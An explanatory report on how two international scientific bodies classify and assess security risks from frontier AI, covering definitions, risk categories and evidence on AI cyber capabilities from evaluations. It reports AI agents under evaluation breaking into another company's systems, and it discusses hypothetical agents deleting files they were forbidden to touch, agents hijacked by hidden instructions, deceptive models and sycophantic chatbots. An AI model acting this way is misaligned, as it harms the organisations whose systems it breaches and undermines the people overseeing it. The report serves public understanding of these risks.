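# How international scientific bodies assess the security risks of frontier AI models

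## The bodies that make these assessments and how they work

Two international bodies regularly publish scientific assessments of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the risks that people will use it to attack others and that humans will lose control of it. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The United Nations General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

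Both bodies write mainly for governments. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The members of both bodies read other people's findings, judge their quality, and set out where experts agree. They don't test models themselves, and neither body is a regulator.

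### The basic terms

A *model* is what training produces, essentially a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A *system* is a model plus whatever a developer builds around it, such as a chat window, filters, or web access.

The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *general-purpose AI* as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. This includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and describes photographs, but not AlphaFold, which does one kind of job, predicting the structures of proteins. The Safety Report is explicitly about general-purpose AI, while the UN Panel focuses mainly on it but also discusses narrower tools, including AlphaFold as an example of what AI has done for science.

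A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. Because this definition is relative, a model stops being a frontier model when others overtake it, even though it can still do just as much harm.

The UN Panel defines an *AI agent* as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools at its disposal. The same model can be an agent in one setting and not in another. A model that tells someone how to book a flight is acting as a chatbot, but it becomes an agent when that person gives it a browser and a payment card and tells it to book the flight. The distinction is a matter of degree, since people can supervise every step, some steps or none.

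A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use, and restrict who gets access. Some of these measures are in the model and others are in the system around it. This distinction is important for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The download does not include the developer's filters and monitoring, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing.

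### The Safety Report

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report. The British government, as host, commissioned Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, to produce it. Britain also agreed to supply the secretariat until the participating countries find the project a long-term home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Staff for the 2026 edition came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

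Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues drew on 75 experts for the interim report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, which came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition drew on about 100 experts. It came out on 29 January 2025, and the team presented it at the Paris summit that February.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explained that no single annual publication could keep up with the pace of change, so the team began to issue shorter Key Updates. One, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. Another, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), came out that November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It narrowed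 the scope to risks that arise at the frontier, dropping subjects such as copyright and environmental impact, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work.

More than 30 people write the Safety Report. The lead writers of the 2026 edition, working under Bengio, were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; to companies and civil society organisations; and to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The company reviewers in 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose models the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to incorporate "where appropriate".

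The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for settling disputes in February 2024. The Chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He and the secretariat first seek consensus on the advisory panel. If that fails, he decides, and any nominee who still disagrees may have the dissent noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules were written for the first report and were due for review before later ones, but the Chair still had ultimate responsibility in 2026.

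The 2026 edition lists an advisory panel of nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN, but this doesn't mean that 29 governments back the findings. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorse any policy or regulatory approach. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. Unlike the summaries for policymakers from the UN's climate panel, the report is not approved line by line by governments.

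The nominations still carry some political weight. Many of the nominees hold public office. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed France's national coordinator for AI and the chief scientific adviser of the British technology ministry among the members, who were expected to promote the findings in their own countries. That list also included a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce, but the February 2026 list has no American member. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to put its name to the final version. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American universities nevertheless helped to write it.

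### The UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments at which the Panel presents its annual report. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its remit is wider than the Safety Report's in nearly every respect but excludes military uses.

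More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members in the autumn of 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, candidates were chosen first for their expertise, then for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and no more than two members could share a nationality. The Secretary-General nominated 40 people, 19 women and 21 men.

The August consensus had broken down by the time of the appointments. The United States asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two Americans nonetheless sit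 on the Panel. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could conflict with the work.

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. UN staff provide the secretariat but do not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The Panel relies on what it calls broad consensus rather than a Chair with the final say, and no member has to endorse every point. At the February vote, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

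The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that first meeting, and is short for its subject. Its findings cover seven domains, from the economy to child safety, and security shares a chapter of about three pages with environmental effects. The Safety Report has about seven pages on cyberattacks and about seven more on biological and chemical risks, so it is usually the better source for detail on a particular danger. The UN Panel adds broad assent from experts in every region.

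Two thematic briefs have followed. On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued an assessment of a breach that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described the brief as an advance unedited version. The other brief, issued in late November, concerned how countries can build their own AI capacity. The Panel found that a country can use existing systems, adapt open models or develop its own, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. It also found that users can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

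Neither body appears to have published anything newer by early December 2026. The Safety Report has had no new edition or Key Update since February. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, and the web page for its *Preliminary Report* links the full report to the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May.

Several people besides Bengio are involved in both bodies. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, are members of the UN Panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN Panel member, was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2025. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to that advisory panel, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments partly reflects the views of the same experts.

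### Informing policy without recommending it

Both bodies' work must be, in the General Assembly's phrase, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Safety Report's 2024 rules bar policy recommendations outright. The writers may report that safety testing before release has become less reliable, as Bengio and colleagues did in February 2026. They may also describe what outside testing, incident reporting or licensing would involve, and what evidence there is that any of these works, but they may not tell governments to adopt one.

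Some statements come close to recommending policy. The UN Panel wrote in July that realising the opportunities of AI safely "requires dedicated investments and policies" to widen access and reward innovation. On a strict reading, this means that anyone who wants that result will need such investments and policies, and it leaves open which policies and how much money. But hardly any government would reject the goal, so in practice the statement differs little from a recommendation.

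Officials who speak about the assessments are under no such restriction, so their statements are best kept separate from the findings. When the Panel's report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, as UN News' *‘The science is here’* reported. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These are his own positions, which the Panel has no mandate to take.

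The restriction is useful because governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of the facts. China, the European Union and Britain all supported the Panel's appointment. The restriction did not satisfy the United States, whose delegate spoke of attempts to "regulate or stifle" technology, although the Panel has no power to do either.

### Who tests the models

Both bodies produce *literature syntheses*, which begin with other people's results. The writers gather papers, company documents and incident records, decide which to trust, and describe the overall picture. Because the field moves faster than academic journals, the Safety Report's rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided they are high quality and the writers acknowledge the sources' limits.

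Testing a model means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. One of the best-known findings in the 2026 edition of the Safety Report is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The Safety Report relied on accounts of these tests. It could question the methods but did not repeat the tests, so flaws in their design may well have passed into the report.

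Developers do most of this testing. They have the models months before anyone else and can run versions with the safeguards switched off. National institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some models, often before release and by arrangement with the companies. Independent evaluators do some testing too. They are mostly small non-profits, and METR and Apollo Research are among the best known. Some testers also help synthesise the evidence. The UK institute staffs the Safety Report's secretariat, and a researcher from Apollo belongs to its writing group.

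An international network, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, links the national institutes. In joint exercises, several members have tested the same models, in different languages and as agents, to see whether their methods give comparable results. These exercises make it easier to synthesize evidence, since results from different laboratories are hard to combine when each has measured something slightly different.

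The OECD has a nominee on the advisory panel and contributed research on how AI might develop. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report draws on this research, along with work by the Forecasting Research Institute, to give more specific scenarios and forecasts. The OECD also runs a repository of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, whose entries include *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (OECD, 2026).

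Synthesizing research takes time, and findings in this field can become badly outdated within a few months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July, the UN Panel cited a study in which the length of such tasks was doubling every four to seven months. The Panel wrote that if that pace held, agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

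## What counts as a security risk

Neither body defines a security risk. Bengio and colleagues define the *security* of an AI system, but only as its resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code. Under that definition, a model that helps someone make nerve gas could still count as secure. The two assessments cover most of what a government would call a security risk under other headings, which also include unreliable chatbots, lost jobs and electronic waste.

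### The Safety Report's three classes

The Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about.

*Malicious use* means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The 2026 edition covers four kinds: crime that relies on AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

A *malfunction* occurs when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, with incorrect or harmful results. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control.

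*Systemic risks* result from widespread deployment. They arise from the way AI changes people's behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a model can do, so they can occur even when the model works well. The 2026 edition discusses effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, cites one of the report's examples, in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. The worry is that the clinicians' own skills may fade.

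The paper warns that the classes are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, if a user tricks a model into writing malware that its developer trained it to refuse, the user is acting maliciously and the model is also failing to operate as its developer intended. The paper also says that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it.

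The *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope to the frontier, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and calls the remaining risks *emerging risks*. The change was meant to avoid overlap with the UN Panel, but it also had a scientific reason. Governments face an *evidence dilemma*, because acting early may lead to ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues argue that this dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, so a careful synthesis can help most there. They also cite the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley, which linked the frontier with misuse, control and cybersecurity, and recognised privacy and fairness as broader concerns.

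Some of these risks have already caused documented harm, so the word "emerging" can be misleading. Dropping a subject doesn't mean the writers thought it was harmless.

### The UN Panel's wider chapter

In its chapter on security, systems and the environment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that AI can "enable harmful operations, become a target of attack and amplify existing threats". The chapter covers attacks on critical infrastructure, hijacked AI agents, deceptive models, and fabricated media that make it harder to tell what is real. It also covers AI's use of electricity and water, its pressure on supplies of critical minerals, and hardware waste. The Panel says poorer countries are more exposed to these risks because they rely on foreign software and have less capacity to limit the damage.

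The Panel doesn't explain why these subjects belong together. What they may have in common is that each can damage something many people depend on, whether or not anyone intends it. That is a reasonable way to think about a society's security, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do. A water shortage near a data centre and a hijacked agent have different causes, and the people who could fix one usually can't fix the other.

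The Panel's three verbs also overlap. When a fraudster uses AI to send more convincing messages, AI is both amplifying an existing threat and enabling his operation. None of the verbs clearly describes an AI system that causes harm on its own. The Panel deals with that possibility separately, under *alignment*, which concerns whether an AI system's behaviour matches human goals and values.

### Tool, target and source

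A clearer way to divide security risks is by the role that the AI system plays.

An attacker can use a frontier AI model as a *tool*, choosing the aim and relying on the model for skill, speed or scale. Developers can respond by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting access, or monitoring for suspicious use.

An AI model can be the *target* of an attack. For example, an attacker may corrupt its training data or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. The legitimate user is a victim of these attacks, so checking the user's identity does little to prevent them.

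An AI model can also be the source of a threat, when it does something harmful that no developer, user or attacker asked for. Bengio distinguished this from AI used as a tool when he presented the UN Panel's findings in July 2026, saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

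The Safety Report's malicious use class mostly covers AI as a tool for causing harm, and its malfunctions class mostly covers AI as a source of harm. The report has no class for AI as a target. An attack on a model would probably go under malicious use, because the attacker intends harm, but none of that class's four topics covers attacks on AI systems. The UN Panel's chapter does name the target role, which is one of its advantages.

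AI can play more than one role in a single event. When an attacker hijacks a coding agent and makes it run harmful commands, the agent is first a target and then a tool. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, AI was the source, but the victim faced much the same problem as after a criminal attack. The Safety Report separates the breach from a criminal attack because it defines a cyberattack as requiring a malicious attempt and classifies cyberattacks as malicious use. Without a malicious person, the breach looks more like a malfunction.

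In its September brief on the breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that a local failure of an AI agent could spread across organisations and national borders. It tentatively suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be only a question of how companies are run, and may now also involve collective security. Collective security usually means that states treat a threat to one as a threat to all, so even this tentative suggestion goes well beyond treating such failures as a company's own problem.

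### Capability, hazard, risk and harm

People who argue about AI often slide from what a model can do to how dangerous it is. Four terms help to keep the steps apart, and Bengio and colleagues define the first three:

- A *capability* is a task that a system can perform, together with how well it performs it in specific conditions.
- A *hazard* is an event or activity with the potential to cause harm.
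- A *risk* is the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm.
- *Harm* has its ordinary meaning: death, injury, loss, or other damage to people and what they value.

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on old software. A model's ability to find a flaw in that software and write code to exploit it is a capability. If a criminal gang starts using the model to search for hospitals to extort, that is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely the gang is to get in and how bad the result would be. For example, there might be a 2% chance this year that the hospital loses its records for a week. The harm would be the cancelled operations and the patients who get worse while they wait.

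The risk can change while the model's capability stays the same. If the hospital fixes the flaw, an attack through it becomes very unlikely. If the hospital keeps paper copies, an attack is just as likely but does less damage. And if the gang hears that the hospital pays ransoms, the risk goes up.

A capability test cannot show by itself how large a risk is. For example, in its summary of the evidence on biological weapons, the UN Panel found that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Researchers have documented many harms from fabricated voices and images, but they lack systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

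The definition of risk also doesn't specify how to combine probability with severity. If the two are simply multiplied, a 1% chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths are equal risks, because both come to ten expected deaths. Someone who thinks a country could recover from the first disaster but perhaps not from the second will still worry more about the second. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic AI risk is about cases like this, and defining terms can't resolve it.

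### The military exclusion

Governments tightened the military exclusion while negotiating the UN Panel's founding resolution. A June 2025 draft stated only that the resolution itself focused on the non-military domain. By 17 July, the draft also limited the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue to that domain, and the UN General Assembly adopted that wording in August.

The Panel therefore left out lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without further human intervention. It also concluded that it could not cover the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. It lists the misuse of these technologies as a gap in the evidence, but only misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups.

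The UN handles military AI separately. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), a resolution that came through its disarmament committee, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI capabilities. Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Shortly before the November 2026 summit in Barbados, negotiators in Geneva extended them only until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The summit also left military AI aside, although Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

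The boundary is hard to draw, partly because the founding resolution doesn't define "military". If a government breaks into a foreign power company's network, the hackers might be soldiers in one country and civilian intelligence officers in another, even if they use the same model in the same way. The 2026 Safety Report has no military exclusion in its statement of scope, and it discusses attackers with links to states. The UN Panel doesn't address armed forces because of its mandate, not because it found the risk to be small.

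### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Safety Report and the European Union's AI Act use the phrase "systemic risk" differently. In the Safety Report, it means a risk from widespread deployment and the social changes that follow, while in the AI Act it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under the definition in AI Act Documents, an online edition of the law, the risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models.

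The Act's preamble, reproduced in *Recital 111* by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It also attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities". Bengio and colleagues use the term "systemic risks" in nearly the opposite sense, only for risks that do not come directly from capabilities.

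A frontier model that could help someone start a pandemic would pose a systemic risk under the EU's definition, but the Safety Report would class this as a malicious-use risk. The Safety Report's definition of systemic risk would cover doctors across Europe losing skills because they relied on a mediocre model, which the EU's definition probably would not. Developers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations under the Act, whereas the Safety Report's label carries none.

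The UN Panel uses "systemic risk" more loosely. It applies the term to *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, and to conflict or collusion among AI agents.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the two bodies' categories to four cases.

| Case | Safety Report | UN Panel | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a manager's voice and orders a bank transfer | Malicious use (criminal content) | Security chapter, as an existing threat that AI amplifies | Tool |
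| A state weapons programme uses a commercial model to develop a nerve agent | Malicious use (biological and chemical risks) | Outside the mandate, if the programme is military | Tool |
| A coding agent deletes a company's files by mistake | Malfunction (reliability) | No exact place; closest to its discussion of AI agents and human oversight | Source |
| Employers replace millions of workers with AI | Systemic risk (labour market) | Economic chapter, outside security | None of the three |

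Voice-clone fraud is easy to classify, but it doesn't fit neatly within the Safety Report's scope. The report cites cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and others in which ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. It is supposed to cover risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, yet it notes that many tools for making fake content are cheap or free and require no technical expertise. A program that only clones voices also isn't general-purpose AI.

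**The weapons programme** would fall within the UN Panel's mandate if a terrorist group put the same questions to the same model. The developer, who may see only the conversation, might have no way to tell who was asking. The Safety Report's class depends on an intention to cause harm, which a government may lack if it sincerely believes that its weapons will deter an attack and never be used. The report's glossary includes nuclear and radiological threats, but its chapter on risks has no section on them, only one on biological and chemical threats.

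The coding agent is hard to classify without knowing why it deleted the files. It may have misread an instruction, which would be a simple reliability failure. An attacker may have hidden a command in a document the agent was reading, which would make the agent a target. Or the agent may have understood that it was forbidden to delete the files and done so anyway, which would be closer to loss of control. Both bodies' categories depend on knowing the cause, but the company would see the same missing files in each case, and investigators might need weeks to work out what happened.

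Severity also matters, but the Safety Report classifies risks by mechanism. It therefore puts the loss of a student's holiday photographs, an annoyance, in the same class as the loss of a hospital's medication records, which could kill people.

**Mass job loss** could happen without an attacker or a malfunction, because AI systems work well. Economists disagree about the net harm. Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, and others expect large falls in employment and wages. The early evidence is also mixed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show effects close to zero.

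The Panel seems right to treat jobs as an economic matter, but job losses can make a security risk worse. If an electricity company dismissed the engineers who could run its network by hand, a later cyberattack or software failure would do more damage. The Safety Report's glossary uses the term *passive loss of control* for a broader version of this problem, in which society's heavy reliance on AI for important functions undermines human control. Despite its name, this is a systemic risk because it arises from society's dependence on AI.

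A practical test is whether an AI system is the tool, the target or the source in an event that could do serious harm. Voice-clone fraud and the weapons programme meet this test, and the coding agent does too if the files are important enough. Mass unemployment does not meet it, even if the harm is severe.

### Looking beyond the frontier

The UN Panel has a wider scope, but the only extended case study in its security chapter also covers frontier models and their ability to find and exploit software flaws.

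Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has argued for a broader view. Before the Barbados summit in November 2026, he told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that discussions of AI risk often focus on frontier models from a few laboratories in the United States or China. Gill accepted that the risks from these models were important, but said that risks "do not arise only at the frontier" and can arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, accountability or understanding of the local context.

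The UN Panel's own report gives the example of Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis, and the antibiotics patients had received as intravenous insecticides. Models less advanced than frontier models can make these errors. The Panel also notes that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits, such as when a scam in East Africa uses a local language and a mobile-money service. Most countries will never build a frontier model, but nearly all will use AI, so this objection matters to many governments.

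Bengio and colleagues reply that evidence is scarcest for risks from future capabilities, where they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. For some other risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, they already have robust evidence. A hospital can check a translation tool by having a bilingual nurse review a few hundred sentences. Governments have no comparably simple way to find out whether next year's models will help someone cause a pandemic, so they have more need of an international group of experts on that question. Studying the best models also gives some warning of what cheaper ones may do later.

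This is a good reason to divide the work, but it doesn't show that the frontier is where most of the harm will occur, because a well-understood problem can hurt more people than a poorly understood one. Gill's point is therefore strongest against governments that treat the Safety Report's list as complete, which the report warns against. It is weaker when the concern is a catastrophe, because a bad translation can kill a patient, but it is hard to see how it could kill a million people.

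## Finding and exploiting software flaws

A *software vulnerability*, or flaw, is a weakness in a program that someone can use to break a computer system's security. An *exploit* is a method of using the weakness, and a *patch* is a change to the program that removes it. Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or patch it, so a model that is good at finding flaws has a *dual-use capability*, one that serves both sides.

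The evidence on this subject has changed faster than either body publishes reports. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI as a tool that human hackers used for parts of their work. By December, models were breaking into well-protected test networks without human help.

### The stages of an attack

Attackers usually start by finding and studying targets. They then find a weakness, prepare the tools to exploit it, and get in. Once inside, they try to keep their access and extend it to more machines, until they can steal the data, lock the files or shut down the equipment they came for. This can take skilled people days or weeks, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack, so being good at one stage isn't enough to succeed.

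In February, models were strongest at writing code and at finding flaws in open-source code, partly because so much of that code is available for training. They were much weaker at completing long attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and got stuck on simple errors until a person stepped in. Attackers therefore planned the strategy themselves, broke the operation into small pieces, and gave the technical pieces to the model.

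### The position in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their attacks. Underground marketplaces were selling ready-made AI tools that lowered the skill a criminal needed. State-linked groups had used models to analyse published flaws, avoid detection and write hacking code. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' reports on the misuse of their own models. These reports probably miss some misuse, because a company can't see what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

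The most automated case came from an AI developer, which reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

The most striking test result came from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Safety Report says that one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. The organisers could calculate that percentage only because they knew how many flaws they had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so it has no equivalent figure, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues describe the 77% simply as vulnerabilities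 in real software and add that the agent placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, a ranking that their fuller account of the competition doesn't mention.

Other results were much less impressive. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

AI's effect on the number of attacks was less clear. AI had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale, and had not created new kinds of attack. Bengio and colleagues thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and fake media, but was probably secondary to other causes in the theft of data and passwords. AI's clearest contribution was therefore to the preparatory work attackers do before they enter a network. Some of the recorded increase in attacks might also come from better detection.

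They did not conclude whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote that the answer would depend partly on future choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards.

### The Mythos case study

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI centred its July case study on this model. The Panel found that advanced preview models had discovered many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing.

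The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. A flaw's age does not show how much damage it could do. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely, which is less serious than taking it over. The FFmpeg flaw is better evidence of the model's ability, because automated testing tools had run the faulty code 5 million times without detecting the problem.

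In the Panel's example from Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model exploited flaws that were already public rather than finding new ones. Its exploits worked reliably and gave an ordinary user full control of the system. Publishing a patch usually reveals the flaw it repairs, so if a model can quickly turn a published flaw into a working exploit, people who install updates late are in more danger.

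Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The Panel describes this as a 1,000% surge in the rate of discovery, but its figures imply a larger increase, to between 14 and 21 times the earlier level. The figures also count fixes rather than discoveries. An engineer has to confirm each problem and change the code, so the number of fixes depends on Mozilla's staff as well as on the model. The total doesn't show how many of the 423 flaws an attacker could have used. It also covers only one month, and the monthly number may well fall once Mozilla has cleared the old flaws that models find easily.

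The CyberGym benchmark gives an AI agent 1,507 tasks, each of which is to produce an input that triggers a known flaw in a real program. The best score was 22.6% a year before the Panel wrote. The previous generation of models reached 66.6%, and the 2026 preview models reached 83.1%. But the agent is told that a flaw exists, so it can skip most of the searching that makes real discovery slow. Triggering a flaw is also only one step towards controlling a machine, let alone a company's network. Bengio and colleagues point out that benchmarks can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the test material.

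These figures all describe finding, reproducing, exploiting or fixing flaws, and none counts attacks. The case study is good evidence of a capability that, as the Panel rightly says, could automate attacks faster than human teams can respond.

### Tests of whole attacks

Most cyber tests measure one skill at a time. To test whether models can combine these skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The attack in one range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

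AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished both ranges.

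| Month (2026) | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The spring ranges were easy targets in some respects. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not conclude that it could do so against well-defended ones.

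AISI also tracks the length of task that models can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would take on each task in a set of narrower cyber tests, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time for this length at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, that is the difference between almost threefold and almost sixfold growth.

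Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could tell that the model had exceeded the trend but not by how much.

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its designers deliberately left no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The run counts in the table come from Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026).

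AISI's Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' capabilities, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide might improve the results. But the models could do worse against a real company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, the test network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave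 the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

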